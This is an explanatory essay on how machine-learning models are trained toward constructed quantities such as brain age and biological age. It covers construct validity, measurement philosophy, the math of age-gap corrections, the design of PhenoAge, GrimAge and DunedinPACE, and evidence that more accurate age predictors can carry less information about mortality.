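# Training AI toward constructed quantities that have no independent ground truth

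## What it means for a training target to have no ground truth

Brain age is a computer model's estimate of a person's age from a brain scan. Researchers train the model on magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans of healthy people of known age, and it learns how the brain typically changes over a lifetime. Brains lose volume as they age, and people with neurodegenerative diseases can lose more, even before they have symptoms. Researchers therefore read a positive brain-age gap, the estimated age minus the actual age, as a hint that the brain is aging fast. A negative gap may mean slow aging, according to *Brain age prediction from MRI scans in neurodegenerative diseases*.

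Suppose a woman of 60 has such a scan and the model returns 66. Her birth certificate confirms her actual age, but there is no equivalent check on the model's figure. A neurologist can test her memory, a scan next year can show whether she has lost tissue, and a pathologist may one day examine her brain, but none of these gives an age to compare with the model's. A second brain-age program would give one, but if it returned 61, she would have no way to tell which program was right.

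Biological age, which other models compute from blood or DNA, also has no independent ground truth. People who train AI systems face a similar problem when they need to score the quality of an answer.

Predictive models are usually trained on many examples, each paired with a recorded answer called a label. Ground truth is a stricter term for an answer that comes from somewhere other than the model and can be used to check a prediction. People often treat the two as the same. The stored answers in AI benchmarks, the standard test sets for comparing AI systems, are called "ground truth" labels, and *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes how scores on popular benchmarks then come to be treated as plain facts about the systems.

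For brain age, the label is chronological age. This is ground truth for the time since birth, and by that standard the woman's 66 is an error of six years. But researchers want to know the condition of the brain, and they use age as a proxy label, which stands in for something they cannot record. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) presents a causal framework for such labels in decisions that people make with an algorithm's help. The proxy stands in for a construct, a quantity that nobody observes directly and that a theory or procedure specifies, such as intelligence or biological age. A construct is a constructed quantity if the only way to get an individual's value is to run a measuring or modelling procedure.

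According to *Disentangling Neurodegeneration with Brain Age Gap Prediction Models*, the "lack of a tangible ground truth" leads developers to judge brain age models mostly by how well they predict chronological age in healthy people.

### Four kinds of target

Many targets that are hard to check are not constructed quantities. For example, nobody can verify today a prediction that a patient will die within five years, but the hospital can check it when the five years are up. *Do we actually need aging clocks?* (Kriukov, Efimov and colleagues, 2025) calls death from any cause "a perfectly measurable metric".

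In other cases, the answer already exists but is hard to get. When a program marks a spot on a scan as probable cancer, a biopsy, in which a doctor removes a little tissue for a pathologist to examine, can show whether the program was right. Most people never have one, since biopsies hurt and carry some risk, so the labels are scarce and come mainly from patients who already looked ill. This can make a model much worse, but the problem is a lack of data, and the developers could get more with money and patients' consent.

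Doctors judge bone age, the maturity of a child's skeleton, by comparing an X-ray of the hand with reference images. Trained readers sometimes disagree, but the profession has a convention that determines which reading counts as correct, and developers can evaluate a program against it.

The authority of such a standard is open to question. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl (1955) imagined a researcher who wants to know whether patients who count the dots in a test figure are compulsively rigid, and who uses a psychiatrist's rating as the standard. The psychiatrist has rated one patient rigid even though he counted no dots. When asked why, the psychiatrist recalls that the man was easygoing but leaned over to straighten a crooked desk blotter. Cronbach and Meehl remarked that counting dots may be as good a sample of rigidity as straightening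 blotters.

Neither waiting nor spending money helps determine a person's brain age, and no profession has agreed on a rule for reading it from a scan. The value is available only as the output of a procedure. If a medical society declared one program the official standard, brain age would resemble bone age, and a rival program could be called wrong in the sense that it disagreed with the standard. That would not settle whether the official program measured anything about the brain.

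### Evidence when no criterion exists

Psychologists faced this problem long before machine learning. They usually validated a test by correlating its scores with a criterion, an independent measure of what they cared about, such as later success in a job or a diagnosis made at the same time. Personality tests had no such criterion. For these cases, an American Psychological Association committee that worked from 1950 to 1954 introduced the term "construct validity", which means the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the construct it is named after.

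Cronbach and Meehl explain the idea with an invented test, X, whose scores correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweaty palms. Claiming that X measures proneness to anxiety takes more evidence, because X might instead measure academic ambition, and ambitious students might sweat over exams. X also correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a person is, .55 with how far painful electric shocks impair a person's thinking, and .68 with an existing anxiety scale. Patients with anxiety states score higher than patients with depression, who score higher than healthy people. X has almost no correlation with social class, career aims or values, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. None of these results is the criterion by itself, but together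 they fit what a theory of anxiety predicts, including which traits should be unrelated to anxiety.

Cronbach and Meehl call the set of linked laws in which a construct occurs its nomological network. Some of these laws may connect one unobservable to another, but at least some must involve observable things for the construct to be scientifically acceptable. A high correlation with something observable can be a reason to doubt a measure. Psychologists first chose items for intelligence tests because success on them rose with age, yet an item that correlated .95 with age among elementary school pupils "would surely be suspect", since children of the same age differ in intelligence.

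If a program measures brain age well, its results should fit several expected relationships. The gap between predicted and actual age should be larger in people with dementia than in healthy people, and larger in people whose memory is failing than in those whose memory is not. Two programs that measure the same thing should also agree about the same scan. *Prediction of brain age using structural magnetic resonance imaging* tested six publicly available programs and found weak support for these relationships. The programs had a modest ability to tell clinical groups apart and to predict who would go on to develop disease, but they agreed poorly with one another, and their outputs had mostly small associations with memory decline and loss of gray matter. Gray matter volume, adjusted for head size or something similar, worked about as well.

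A failed prediction does not show whether the test fails to measure the construct, the theory is wrong, or the study was a poor trial of either. *Do Transformers and CNNs Learn Different Concepts of Brain Age?* discusses work by Vidal-Pineiro and colleagues, who argue that birth weight and genes affect the brain-age gap more than actual change in the brain over the years does. One could conclude that the gap does not measure aging, or one could keep the gap and change the theory, so that the gap now stands for a lasting difference between people, present since early life. Cronbach and Meehl allow the second response, but they say that changing the theory redefines the construct, which then needs fresh data before anyone trusts it. They warn that a test developer who privately thinks "so much the worse for the theory" is on the way to delusion without further research on a better theory.

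They add that people can validate a construct in public only if they share roughly the same network, which is a problem for aging research. If one psychologist means open assault by "aggressiveness" and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence will convince one and not the other. *Contextualizing aging clocks and properly describing biological age* (Johnson and Shokhirev, 2024) cites a survey of scientists at a 2019 symposium on the biology of aging, 86% of whom agreed that no single metric can or should measure aging. Researchers who hold that view will struggle to agree on what a biological age should predict.

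Researchers also praise this method more than they use it. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are. AI research has a similar problem. Branford and Kraft cite a review of 445 language model benchmarks, more than half of which had either a contested definition of what they measured or no definition.

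### Whether 66 can be wrong

All this evidence bears on whether a score is named appropriately. It doesn't settle whether the woman's 66 is an estimate of something in her head or only the result of a calculation.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* describes realists about a quantity as holding that it exists whether or not anyone measures it. Operationalism is the view that the procedure for measuring a quantity fixes what the quantity is. This view comes from the physicist Percy Bridgman, whose laboratory produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had reached before. Every known gauge broke down, so he had to invent new ways to measure the pressure (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Operationalism*, 2009). He came to think that even length is strictly several concepts, one for rulers and another for light signals, which share a name because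 their results agree where both apply.

On the realist view, the program's answer of 66 can be wrong. The woman's brain has some true age, say 63, and a better program would come closer to it. Nobody will ever be able to observe that age, but that is a limit on what people can know. On the strict operationalist view, her brain has no true age apart from the procedure's output. The procedure can still go wrong if a technician loads the wrong scan, and it is unreliable if it gives 66 in the morning and 59 in the afternoon, but once it has run properly, its output is the brain age. The philosopher Donald Gillies pointed out that if the method defines the concept, the method is automatically valid, and there is no point in asking whether it is.

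The difference matters when two procedures disagree. *Exploring the Relationships between Lifestyle Patterns and Epigenetic Biological Age Measures* scored one group of men on several aging clocks, models that estimate biological age or the pace of aging from biological measurements (here, chemical marks on DNA). The men's average age was 64 by Horvath's clock and 34 by Hannum's. A realist will suspect a serious error, perhaps only in the sample processing. A strict operationalist will see two different quantities and nothing to explain. Both clocks were trained to predict chronological age, so the men's dates of birth would show which clock predicted that less accurately, but not which was further off as a measure of biological age.

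Operationalism and realism both have problems. If operationalism is right, a new version of a brain-age program cannot improve on the old one, because it measures something else, and it is hard to see why anyone works on accuracy. The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that having a separate concept for every instrument would multiply concepts without end and defeat the aim of a simple, unified science. Realists have to meet a different requirement. The psychometrician Denny Borsboom defines a test as valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. Shrinking tissue exists and changes a scan, but a realist about brain age would have to show that one further thing, the brain's age, makes the tissue shrink. Brain age may instead be a summary of many separate changes, much as a price index summarizes many prices without causing any of them.

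One can hold a milder form of both views, accepting that people choose the procedure and that a good choice may capture something real. Bradburn, Cartwright and Fuller (2016) draw a similar line between realism and what they call nominalism. Aging researchers tend to mix the two attitudes with little notice. *Biomarkers of aging for the identification and evaluation of longevity interventions* (2023) defines a biomarker of aging as a parameter that "predicts biological age", which implies that biological age already exists to be predicted, but it has also become common to call any clock's output biological age. Johnson and Shokhirev, who both work for a company that developed a clock, would keep "biological age" for the abstract idea and name each output after its clock or its input data. Bridgman recommended something similar for length.

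### Every clock its own biological age

Kriukov and colleagues take an operationalist view of biological age. They argue that it is abstract and nobody can measure it, so it exists only as the output of an algorithm that is supposed to measure it. The training data and the design of the model therefore define it, and "every new clock defines its own biological age". A realist could agree that nobody observes biological age and still deny that it exists only as an output. But the claim describes current practice well. *Dynamical network stability analysis of multiple biological ages provides a framework* (2023) counts several different measures as biological ages: the frailty index, which is an average of health deficits; the Horvath and Hannum clocks, which predict chronological age; and PhenoAge and GrimAge, which start from the risk of death.

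The choice of clock can determine whether a treatment counts as slowing aging. In CALERIE, a trial of long-term caloric restriction that Kriukov and colleagues discuss, the treatment significantly lowered PhenoAge and DunedinPACE, a measure of the pace of aging, but had no significant effect on GrimAge or on the Horvath and Hannum clocks.

Kriukov and colleagues do not leave it at that, because they also hold that a clock can fail. In their account a person's biological age is, conceptually, the chronological age at which the average member of a reference population shows the same pattern of age-related features. In practice the number should meet four criteria:

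1. It predicts how long a person has left to live better than chronological age does.
2. It predicts when chronic age-related diseases will begin better than chronological age does.
3. It separates patients with age-related diseases from healthy people of the same chronological age.
4. It is in units of time, like chronological age.

Researchers can never observe a biological age, but they can test a clock against these criteria because deaths, illnesses and diagnoses are recorded. *Epigenetic Aging Clocks Benchmark* (Kriukov, Efimov and colleagues, 2025) proposes a common method and data set for comparing clocks, based on how well they distinguish healthy people from those with conditions that accelerate aging. *A unified framework for systematic curation and evaluation of aging biomarkers* (Ying, Paulson and colleagues) found no correlation between how well traditional clocks predict chronological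 age and how well they predict death. Most studies that introduce a clock check it against only a few of the four criteria.

Even an aging clock that passed every test would not have found a person's one true age. If five years were added to all its outputs, it would still rank people in the same order, separate the sick from the healthy as well as before, and report in years. The conceptual definition rules out this shift because an average 60-year-old must come out at 60. But two clocks that are both right about the average can still give different ages for the same person's scan.

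Kriukov and colleagues ask why a clock's extra quantity is needed if the tests are all about death and disease. A model can predict those events directly from the same measurements, and reducing the measurements to one number first may discard information. They see a use for clocks as an easily understood summary, and as a substitute for outcomes that a clinical trial would need decades to observe, provided that the clocks become much more reliable.

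Cronbach and Meehl argued more generally that a construct such as anxiety is useful because a counselor has to forecast how people will behave in situations nobody has studied, whereas predicting sweaty palms requires only a correlation. An aging clock would be useful in the same way if it correctly predicted the effect of a treatment no one has tried. But Kriukov and colleagues caution that a clock trained on adult blood should be used only on adult blood, because it may indicate a rejuvenation that has not happened when applied to cells reprogrammed in a dish, which resemble nothing in the training data.

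## How a number called brain age or biological age is produced

Nearly all the work of building a brain-age program goes into predicting chronological age, which is already known. Researchers connect the output to aging only at the end, when they name it "brain age."

### From scans to a gap

*Do Transformers and CNNs Learn Different Concepts of Brain Age?* describes a typical case. The researchers took brain scans of 46,381 people aged 44 to 83 from UK Biobank, a large British health study. They counted people as healthy if they had no recorded mental disorder or disease of the nervous system, so someone with diabetes or heart disease could qualify. They removed the skull from each image, aligned the brains to a standard template and cropped the images to one size. They then trained a neural network on scans of 27,538 healthy people, adjusting its 46 million parameters to reduce the squared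 difference between predicted and actual ages. On 1,172 healthy people not used in training, the network's predictions were off by 2.66 years on average.

The simplest version of this method is a linear regression. If C is chronological age and x₁ to xₘ are the features, such as the volumes of brain regions, the predicted age is

Ĉ = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₘxₘ

and the computer picks the coefficients that make the squared errors as small as possible. First-generation clocks, the aging clocks that developers train to predict chronological age, do this with blood measurements or with chemical marks on DNA. Sluiskes, Goeman and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the biological and statistical assumptions of cross-sectional biological age predictors*, call it by far the most popular way to estimate biological age.

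The developers then declare that Ĉ is also their estimate of biological age, B. The regression doesn't support this, because it doesn't include B. They mostly want the aging divergence, Δ, which is the part of biological age that chronological age does not account for. They estimate Δ from the residual, the error that remains after the model has predicted age as well as it can.

In the regression, though, the residual is just error. The model defines age as a weighted sum of the features plus a random term, and Sluiskes and colleagues point out that on this definition the residuals are "nothing but noise". Some of the noise may well reflect aging, but some comes from blurred scans and from brains that have been unusually small since birth. *DunedinPACNI estimates the longitudinal Pace of Aging from a single brain image* (Whitman, Elliott and colleagues, 2025) adds that generations grew up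 with different exposures and that the sickest people die before they can be scanned. The residual combines all of these effects. Training also reduces the residual, and a model that predicted age perfectly would leave no gap to interpret.

The healthy group also matters because it sets the standard for normal aging. A program trained on unusually fit volunteers will tend to estimate that ordinary people are older than they are.

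### Why older people come out too young

Raw gaps have a well-known bias because features carry only partial information about age. When a scan could belong to a person of 65 or of 80, a guess closer to the sample's average age keeps squared errors low. Predictions therefore come out too low for older people and too high for younger people, a pattern statisticians call regression to the mean.

Suppose that researchers plot predicted age against actual age and the best-fitting line is

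predicted age = 18 + 0.7C

The average 60-year-old then gets a prediction of 60, the average 50-year-old gets 53 and the average 80-year-old gets 74. The gap of −6 at age 80 carries no information about 80-year-olds' brains. A 70-year-old man with a predicted age of 68 has a raw gap of −2, which looks like slow aging. But the average prediction for 70-year-olds in this sample is 67, one year below his, so his corrected gap is +1, which looks like fast aging.

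The slope of the line depends on how well the model predicts age. For a linear regression, on the data used to fit it, the slope equals R², the share of the variation in age that the model explains. With an R² of 0.7, predicted ages are on average 30% closer to the mean age than true ages are. The UK Biobank network reached an R² of 0.81, so its predictions should still be about a fifth closer.

*Cross-sectional evaluation of cardiovascular biological age using point-of-care ultrasound* (Amster, Goshen and colleagues, 2026) describes two common ways to make the correction. The offset method, from Beheshti and colleagues, subtracts the gap expected at each age. The expected gap for the man of 70 is −3, so his gap of −2 becomes +1. Cole's method rescales the predicted age so that the line has a slope of one. The man's predicted age of 68 becomes (68 − 18) ÷ 0.7, or 71.4, and his gap becomes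 +1.4.

With this line, Cole's method makes everyone's gap about 43% larger than the offset method does. The order of people stays the same, so the choice of method hardly affects a correlation, but it can change who passes a fixed cutoff. Amster and colleagues, who used the offset method, report that people whose hearts appeared at least two years older than their actual age had higher odds of metabolic syndrome, a cluster of conditions such as high blood pressure and a large waist. Someone with an offset gap of 1.5 years would have fallen below that cutoff, but with the example line Cole's method would give the same person a gap of 2.1 years, which is above it.

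If the straight line fits well, either correction makes the average gap zero at every age, so a corrected gap compares a person with others of the same age in the sample. If all the 70-year-olds in the sample had aged badly, perhaps because of something that happened to their generation, the correction would hide it. The offset method also uses the person's real age to calculate the result, which inflates any accuracy figure that researchers compute afterwards.

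### A model with biological age in it

Klemera and Doubal proposed an alternative in 2006 that starts from biological age instead of adding it at the end. Their first assumption, as *Progress in biological age research* sets it out, is that

B = C + Δ

where Δ varies from person to person and averages zero. They also assume that biological age drives each marker x, such as blood pressure, along a straight line with some random scatter:

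x = q + kB + scatter

Here researchers reverse the regression and fit each marker on age to get its starting value q, its yearly change k and its scatter s. They can then turn any reading x into an age, (x − q) ÷ k, and average these ages across the markers, weighting each by k²/s². A marker that changes a lot with age and scatters little therefore gets more weight.

A 55-year-old might have one marker with a reading typical of age 70 and another with a reading typical of age 58. The first marker's scatter is as large as ten years' worth of change, and the second's is as large as five years' worth. The weights are therefore 1/100 and 1/25, and the weighted average is 60.4. Klemera and Doubal gave a second formula that treats chronological age as one more marker. Its weight depends on how widely biological age varies among people of the same age, which researchers can't observe and have to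 estimate. If they estimate that spread at five years, the person's biological age drops to 58.0. *Molecular markers, mechanisms and metrics of biological aging* notes that using chronological age this way is controversial.

Researchers estimate k from how a marker changes with chronological age, C, because that is the only age they have, and then use the same k for Δ. This assumes that a marker that rises by two units with each year of age is also two units higher in someone who is biologically a year older than their peers. Sluiskes and colleagues call this the identical-association assumption. It is not explicit in ordinary regression, which has no model of biological age, but the regression's weights would make sense if it were true.

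They proved that nobody can test the assumption with data from a single point in time, and illustrated this by simulating 1,000 people, each with a chronological age (C), a Δ and two markers. The true marker depended on C + Δ, while the false one depended on C plus a different random quantity of the same size, unrelated to aging. The two markers looked the same when plotted against chronological age, and every method gave them the same weight. Only the true marker contained information about Δ, and the researchers could identify it only because they had generated the data.

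Sluiskes and colleagues object to defining biological age as whatever the model predicts, though that would avoid the problem. Under that definition, they argue, the percentage of gray hair on someone's head would be a valid measure of biological age simply because it goes up with age.

The assumption is probably somewhat useful but not quite true. The scoping review *Molecular markers, mechanisms and metrics of biological aging* describes a comparison of methods on 68 clinical markers, in which Klemera and Doubal's method, ordinary regression and a third approach all predicted death better than chronological age did. Sluiskes and colleagues think that a marker that rises or falls with age usually changes in the same direction with Δ, even when the size of the change differs.

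### Turning a risk of death into years

Second-generation clocks avoid this assumption because their developers train them to predict deaths, or clinical measures that predict death. Death is observable, but predicting it gives a risk rather than a biological age, so the developers have to convert that risk into years.

Levine, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *An epigenetic biomarker of aging for lifespan and healthspan*, built the PhenoAge clock in two stages. The first stage used a national survey that collected blood from 9,926 American adults and tracked deaths among them for over 23 years. A regression on survival selected chronological age and nine of 42 clinical markers, including blood sugar, a liver protein and variation in red blood cell size. In the resulting risk score, one extra percentage point of variation in red cell size raises the score as much as about four extra years of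 age.

The score gives each person's risk of dying within ten years. To convert this risk into an age, the developers fitted a second model that predicts the same risk from age alone. *Methods for analysing wildlife DNA methylation data* explains that they set the two risks equal and solved for age. If a woman's blood markers give her a 12% risk, and the age-only model predicts a 12% risk at age 66, her phenotypic age is 66.

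Phenotypic age comes from a blood panel. Levine and colleagues then trained a regression to predict it from DNA, using data from 456 people in an Italian study. The regression selected 513 of 20,169 DNA sites. The DNA version of PhenoAge therefore estimates a number that is itself an estimate. The blood version predicts illness and death better, and Levine and colleagues recommend clinical measures like it when the aim is only to predict risk from blood. They see the DNA version as more useful for studying how aging works, since it can also be used on other tissues.

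Lu, Quach and colleagues built GrimAge in two stages (*DNA methylation GrimAge strongly predicts lifespan and healthspan*, 2019). They first trained models to estimate 88 blood proteins and a person's lifetime smoking from DNA methylation. Only 12 of the protein estimates correlated above 0.35 with the real levels in people outside the training set. They then fitted a regression on time to death, which retained seven of those 12 estimates, along with the smoking estimate, age and sex. The smoking estimate also predicts death among people who never smoked, so it must reflect something other than their own smoking.

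The result is the logarithm of a relative risk of death. Lu and colleagues converted it to years by scaling and shifting it so that its average and spread matched those of chronological age in the training sample. They describe it as a mortality risk estimator that, "metaphorically speaking", estimates biological age.

The increase in risk that a year of GrimAge represents therefore depends on the training sample. Suppose that the log risk of death rises by 0.1 with each year of age, and that the other markers, unrelated to age, add variation with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the ages in the sample have a standard deviation of five years, the matching makes a doubled risk of death equal to 4.9 years of GrimAge. If the standard deviation is ten years, it equals 6.2. GrimAge also has a second version, built in the same way from more components, so one blood sample can have two GrimAge values.

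### Defining the number first

*LinAge2* (Fong, Denisov and colleagues, 2025) defines a person's true biological age as the age at which members of a reference cohort have the same risk of death and age-related disease. PhenoAge's conversion follows the same idea. Because the adult risk of death doubles about every eight years, someone with twice the normal risk for their age is biologically about eight years older than their actual age, and someone with four times the risk is about sixteen years older.

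The paper on LinAge2, a biological age clock, describes two men aged 72. The clock put the biological age of one, an obese smoker, more than 16 years above his actual age, and he died of diabetes 5.4 years later. It put the other's 7.6 years below his actual age, and he lived to 91. The researchers picked these examples, so they don't test the clock, but they show what its output is supposed to mean.

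The definition picks out a unique age only after someone has chosen the cohort, and only if death and disease give the same age, although Fong and colleagues say the age is unique. A man with severe arthritis and a strong heart might match 75-year-olds on disease and 65-year-olds on risk of death, and the definition does not determine which age is his.

Sluiskes, Goeman and colleagues (2024), in *The AccelerAge framework*, use expected remaining life alone. If T is the age at death, a person of age c with markers x has the biological age b that satisfies

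E(T − c | T > c, x) = E(T − b | T > b)

A person's biological age is the age at which the average person can expect to live as many more years as this person can. Researchers look up the average person's remaining years in a life table. In their example, a heavy smoker of 50 can expect to live 20 more years. Men in general can expect 20 more years at 57, so his biological age is 57.

The researchers estimate the left side with an accelerated failure time model. It multiplies a person's age by some factor, whereas most survival models multiply the risk of death at each age. If a person's factor is 1.1, their chance of reaching 50 is the same as the average person's chance of reaching 55. The researchers like this model because it fits the metaphor of a clock that runs fast or slow.

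A patient may be surprised that, under this definition, his biological age also depends on the life table used. With a different table, the smoker would still have 20 years left, but his biological age would change. Sluiskes and colleagues used separate tables for men and women, and since women live longer, a woman with the same life expectancy as a man has a higher biological age than he does.

On metabolic measurements from UK Biobank, AccelerAge and a GrimAge-style clock were about equally good at predicting who would die sooner, but AccelerAge's ages corresponded better to the death rates that followed. UK Biobank participants live longer than the British population as a whole, so their biological ages should on average be lower than their chronological ages. AccelerAge's were, whereas the GrimAge-style clock centers its outputs on chronological age by design. The comparison slightly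 favors AccelerAge, because it converts the ages back to death rates using the same kind of life table that AccelerAge uses to produce its ages.

### Measuring a rate

DunedinPACE estimates a rate of aging rather than an age. *DunedinPACE, a DNA methylation biomarker of the pace of aging* (Belsky, Caspi and colleagues, 2022) uses data from a study of 1,037 people born in Dunedin, New Zealand, in 1972 and 1973. Researchers measured 19 markers of the heart, lungs, kidneys, liver, gums and other systems in the participants at ages 26, 32, 38 and 45. For each person, they estimated how fast each marker changed, added up the 19 rates, and scaled the total so that the average was 1. The slowest person aged 0.40 biological years per calendar year and the fastest 2.44.

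Because everyone was the same age, neither chronological age nor generation could explain the differences. The researchers had measured the changes over time, so they did not need to interpret the gap between predicted and actual age. But they still chose which 19 markers to include and decided that the sum of the changes counts as aging. A "biological year" here is the average amount of change in this group over one calendar year.

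Few studies can follow people for two decades, so Belsky and colleagues trained a regression to predict the 20-year pace from blood taken at age 45. The regression uses 173 DNA sites, and its output correlated 0.78 with the measured pace in the people it was trained on. A score of 1.2 means that someone's DNA resembles that of people who declined 20% faster than the Dunedin average between ages 26 and 45, not that the person is declining 20% faster than others of the same age. Among 1,175 British adults aged 28 to 95, older people tended to have higher scores.

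Whitman and colleagues trained a model to predict the same 20-year pace from brain scans of 860 Dunedin members. Its predictions correlated 0.42 with the measured pace in people held out of training. A brain scan can thus yield a brain age or a pace of aging for the whole body, depending on which label the model is trained to predict. Whitman and colleagues say the predicted pace has no clear units and use it only to compare people within a study.

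| Method | What researchers observe | What they stipulate | What the output means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain age and first-generation clocks | Features and dates of birth | The predicted age is biological age, and its error reflects aging | The age that the model predicts from these features |
| Klemera-Doubal | Markers and dates of birth | Markers respond to Δ just as they do to age | The age that best fits all the markers together |
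| PhenoAge | Blood markers, deaths and DNA marks | Ten-year risk of death stands for aging | The age at which that risk is average, as estimated from DNA |
| GrimAge | Proteins, smoking, deaths and DNA marks | The risk score has the same average and spread as age | A relative risk of death on a scale of years |
| AccelerAge | Markers, deaths and a life table | Expected remaining life stands for aging | The age at which the average person has as long left |
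| DunedinPACE | Changes in 19 markers, and DNA marks | The summed change is aging, and its average is 1 | A speed relative to one New Zealand cohort |

### How much the procedure changes the answer

Some choices make little difference. The UK Biobank researchers worried that different kinds of neural network might learn different brain ages. The brain changes in many ways with age, for example its fluid-filled spaces grow and its hippocampus shrinks, and a network could predict age well from only some of these changes. The researchers compared a convolutional network, which builds up features from neighboring parts of an image, with two transformers, which can combine information from distant parts.

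The convolutional network and the better transformer had nearly identical errors, 2.66 and 2.67 years, and the other transformer had an error of 3.02 years. Predictions from different networks correlated at 0.91 to 0.94, not much lower than the 0.94 to 0.98 when the same network was retrained from a new random start. The gaps ranged from small in epilepsy to medium or large in multiple sclerosis, but for each disease they were about the same size across networks. The researchers found no substantial difference between the brain ages that the networks had learned.

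This is good evidence about groups of patients but weaker evidence about individuals, because any two programs that predict age well will correlate strongly just by tracking age. If two sets of predictions each correlate about 0.9 with actual age, as an R² of 0.81 suggests, then a correlation of 0.94 between them implies a correlation of only about 0.7 between their gaps from actual age. The three networks also had the same training scans, label and definition of healthy, while the six publicly available programs that agreed poorly with one another did not have all three in common.

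Different clocks can give widely different ages for the same DNA. Levine and colleagues report that the Horvath, Hannum and PhenoAge clocks share only five DNA sites. In *Epigenetic Age Feedback as a Catalyst for Sustained Lifestyle Change*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran 14 clocks on 140 samples from people with an average age of 62. The clock that best predicted chronological age was off by 3.6 years on average, while others were off by about 10 to more than 40. Most of the clocks gave the majority of participants an age below their actual one, but three, including Horvath's, classed more participants as aging fast than aging slowly. Clocks of the same generation generally agreed better with each other than with the rest.

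Part of this is probably technical. Horvath's and Hannum's clocks correlate above 0.90 with age in samples that cover the full range of adult ages, so errors of decades suggest that some of the clocks were poorly suited to these samples or to how they were processed. Even under better conditions, a clock can give different ages for the same material. *Functional, molecular, and digital measurements of biological age* (Cheema, Boztepe and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which repeat runs of Horvath's clock differed by a median of 3.6 years.

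Clocks that use different kinds of data agree even less. Amster and colleagues gave healthy Israeli volunteers over age 50 a heart ultrasound, a blood test and an electrocardiogram, and used a separate clock for each. They applied the label "accelerated agers" to the fifth of people with the largest corrected gaps on each clock. Of the 237 people with both ultrasound and blood results, each clock flagged 47. Only 15 people were on both lists, and chance would put about 9 there. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.15 for ultrasound and blood and 0.04 for blood and the electrocardiogram.

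The raw ages from the ultrasound and blood clocks correlate much more strongly, at 0.66, but both clocks track chronological age. The published correlations imply that controlling for chronological age would reduce the correlation to about 0.03.

Amster and colleagues conclude that the clocks capture different parts of the body's physiology. That may be right, since a person's heart could be in worse shape than their blood. The people flagged by the ultrasound clock were heavier than the others, and 23% of them had metabolic syndrome, compared with 10% of the others, so the flags were not purely random. But random error in either clock would also make the two clocks flag different people. Testing the same people again a few weeks later would help separate these explanations. If each clock flagged the same people as before and the two still disagreed, they would be measuring different things,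 and a report of a patient's biological age would need to name the clock used.

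## Why predicting age better can measure aging worse

A model that predicted chronological age perfectly would give the 60-year-old woman a brain age of 60, and would do the same for every other 60-year-old, including those with dementia. Every brain-age gap would be zero, so the gap would carry no information about anyone's brain. Aging researchers call this the biomarker paradox. Kriukov and colleagues write that such a clock would help in forensics, where investigators may need an unidentified person's age, but would be "absolutely irrelevant for health assessment".

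The paradox doesn't determine what happens as an imperfect model improves, and every model is imperfect. Only part of a gap reflects Δ. Developers can make the gaps more informative by reducing the rest, such as laboratory error, or less informative by finding features that follow the calendar regardless of a person's health. Both changes shrink the gaps and lower the error in predicted age, so developers who look only at that error can't tell which has happened.

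### More training data, weaker links with death

In *Improved precision of epigenetic clock estimates across tissues*, Zhang, Vallerga and colleagues (2019) were the first to show in a large sample that a clock can lose information about aging as it gets better at predicting age. They gathered 13,661 DNA samples, nearly all from blood, from 14 groups of people aged 2 to 104. They estimated that the chemical marks on the DNA could account for almost 100% of the variation in age if researchers knew the effect of every mark exactly, so a nearly perfect age predictor is possible in principle, given enough data.

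They then built predictors from training samples of increasing size, using two methods. Elastic net uses a limited number of DNA sites, while best linear unbiased prediction (BLUP) gives every site a small weight. Errors fell as the samples grew, and the best elastic net predictor had a typical error of about two years.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the gaps still predicted death in two groups of Scots, born in 1921 and 1936. The people in each group were almost exactly the same age when they gave blood, so chronological age could hardly confuse the results. Of the 436 people in the older group, 386 had died, as had 214 of the 906 in the younger group. The researchers tested each group only with predictors trained without that group's data. As the training samples grew from 335 people to 12,710, the statistical evidence for a link between the gap and death weakened.

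The table gives hazard ratios for a gap that is five years larger. A hazard ratio of 1.12 means a 12% higher death rate, and 1.00 means no difference. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals, which are the ranges of values that fit the data reasonably well.

| Predictor | Hazard ratio, born 1921 | Hazard ratio, born 1936 | Standard deviation of predicted ages (1921, 1936) |
|---|---|---|---|
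| Hannum's clock | 1.12 (1.02–1.23) | 1.18 (1.02–1.37) | 6.2 and 5.7 years |
| Horvath's clock | 1.09 (1.00–1.20) | 1.19 (1.06–1.32) | 6.9 and 6.4 years |
| Elastic net, largest training sample | 1.08 (0.91–1.27) | 1.00 (0.79–1.28) | 3.6 and 3.2 years |
| BLUP, largest training sample | 1.20 (0.99–1.46) | 1.25 (0.95–1.64) | 3.3 and 2.8 years |

The elastic net predictor, which Zhang and colleagues call their best, showed no association with death in either group, whereas the older and less accurate clocks by Hannum and Horvath did show one.

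The BLUP results were not statistically significant, but their hazard ratios are higher than those of the older clocks, partly because a five-year gap is unusual for an accurate predictor and common for an inaccurate one. A fairer comparison uses a typical gap for each clock, of one standard deviation. On that scale, the hazard ratios for BLUP are about 1.13 in both groups, compared with 1.15 and 1.21 for Hannum's clock, 1.13 and 1.25 for Horvath's, and 1.06 and 1.00 for elastic net. So greater accuracy probably weakened the link with death, but by much less for BLUP than for elastic net. Zhang and colleagues concede that two groups may be too few to detect a weak association.

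They also traced some of the older clocks' information to the mix of white cells in the blood. Different types of white cell carry different marks on their DNA, and the mix is itself related to the risk of death. The gaps from the Hannum and Horvath clocks were linked especially to DNA sites that differ between cell types, while the gaps from the new predictors were not. When the researchers adjusted for measured cell counts, the older clocks' associations with death also weakened, and none remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Zhang and colleagues treat the cell mix as a confounder, something that produces a misleading association, but one could instead regard it as a part of aging that the older clocks captured by accident. The data can't settle this, because the answer depends on what biological age is supposed to include.

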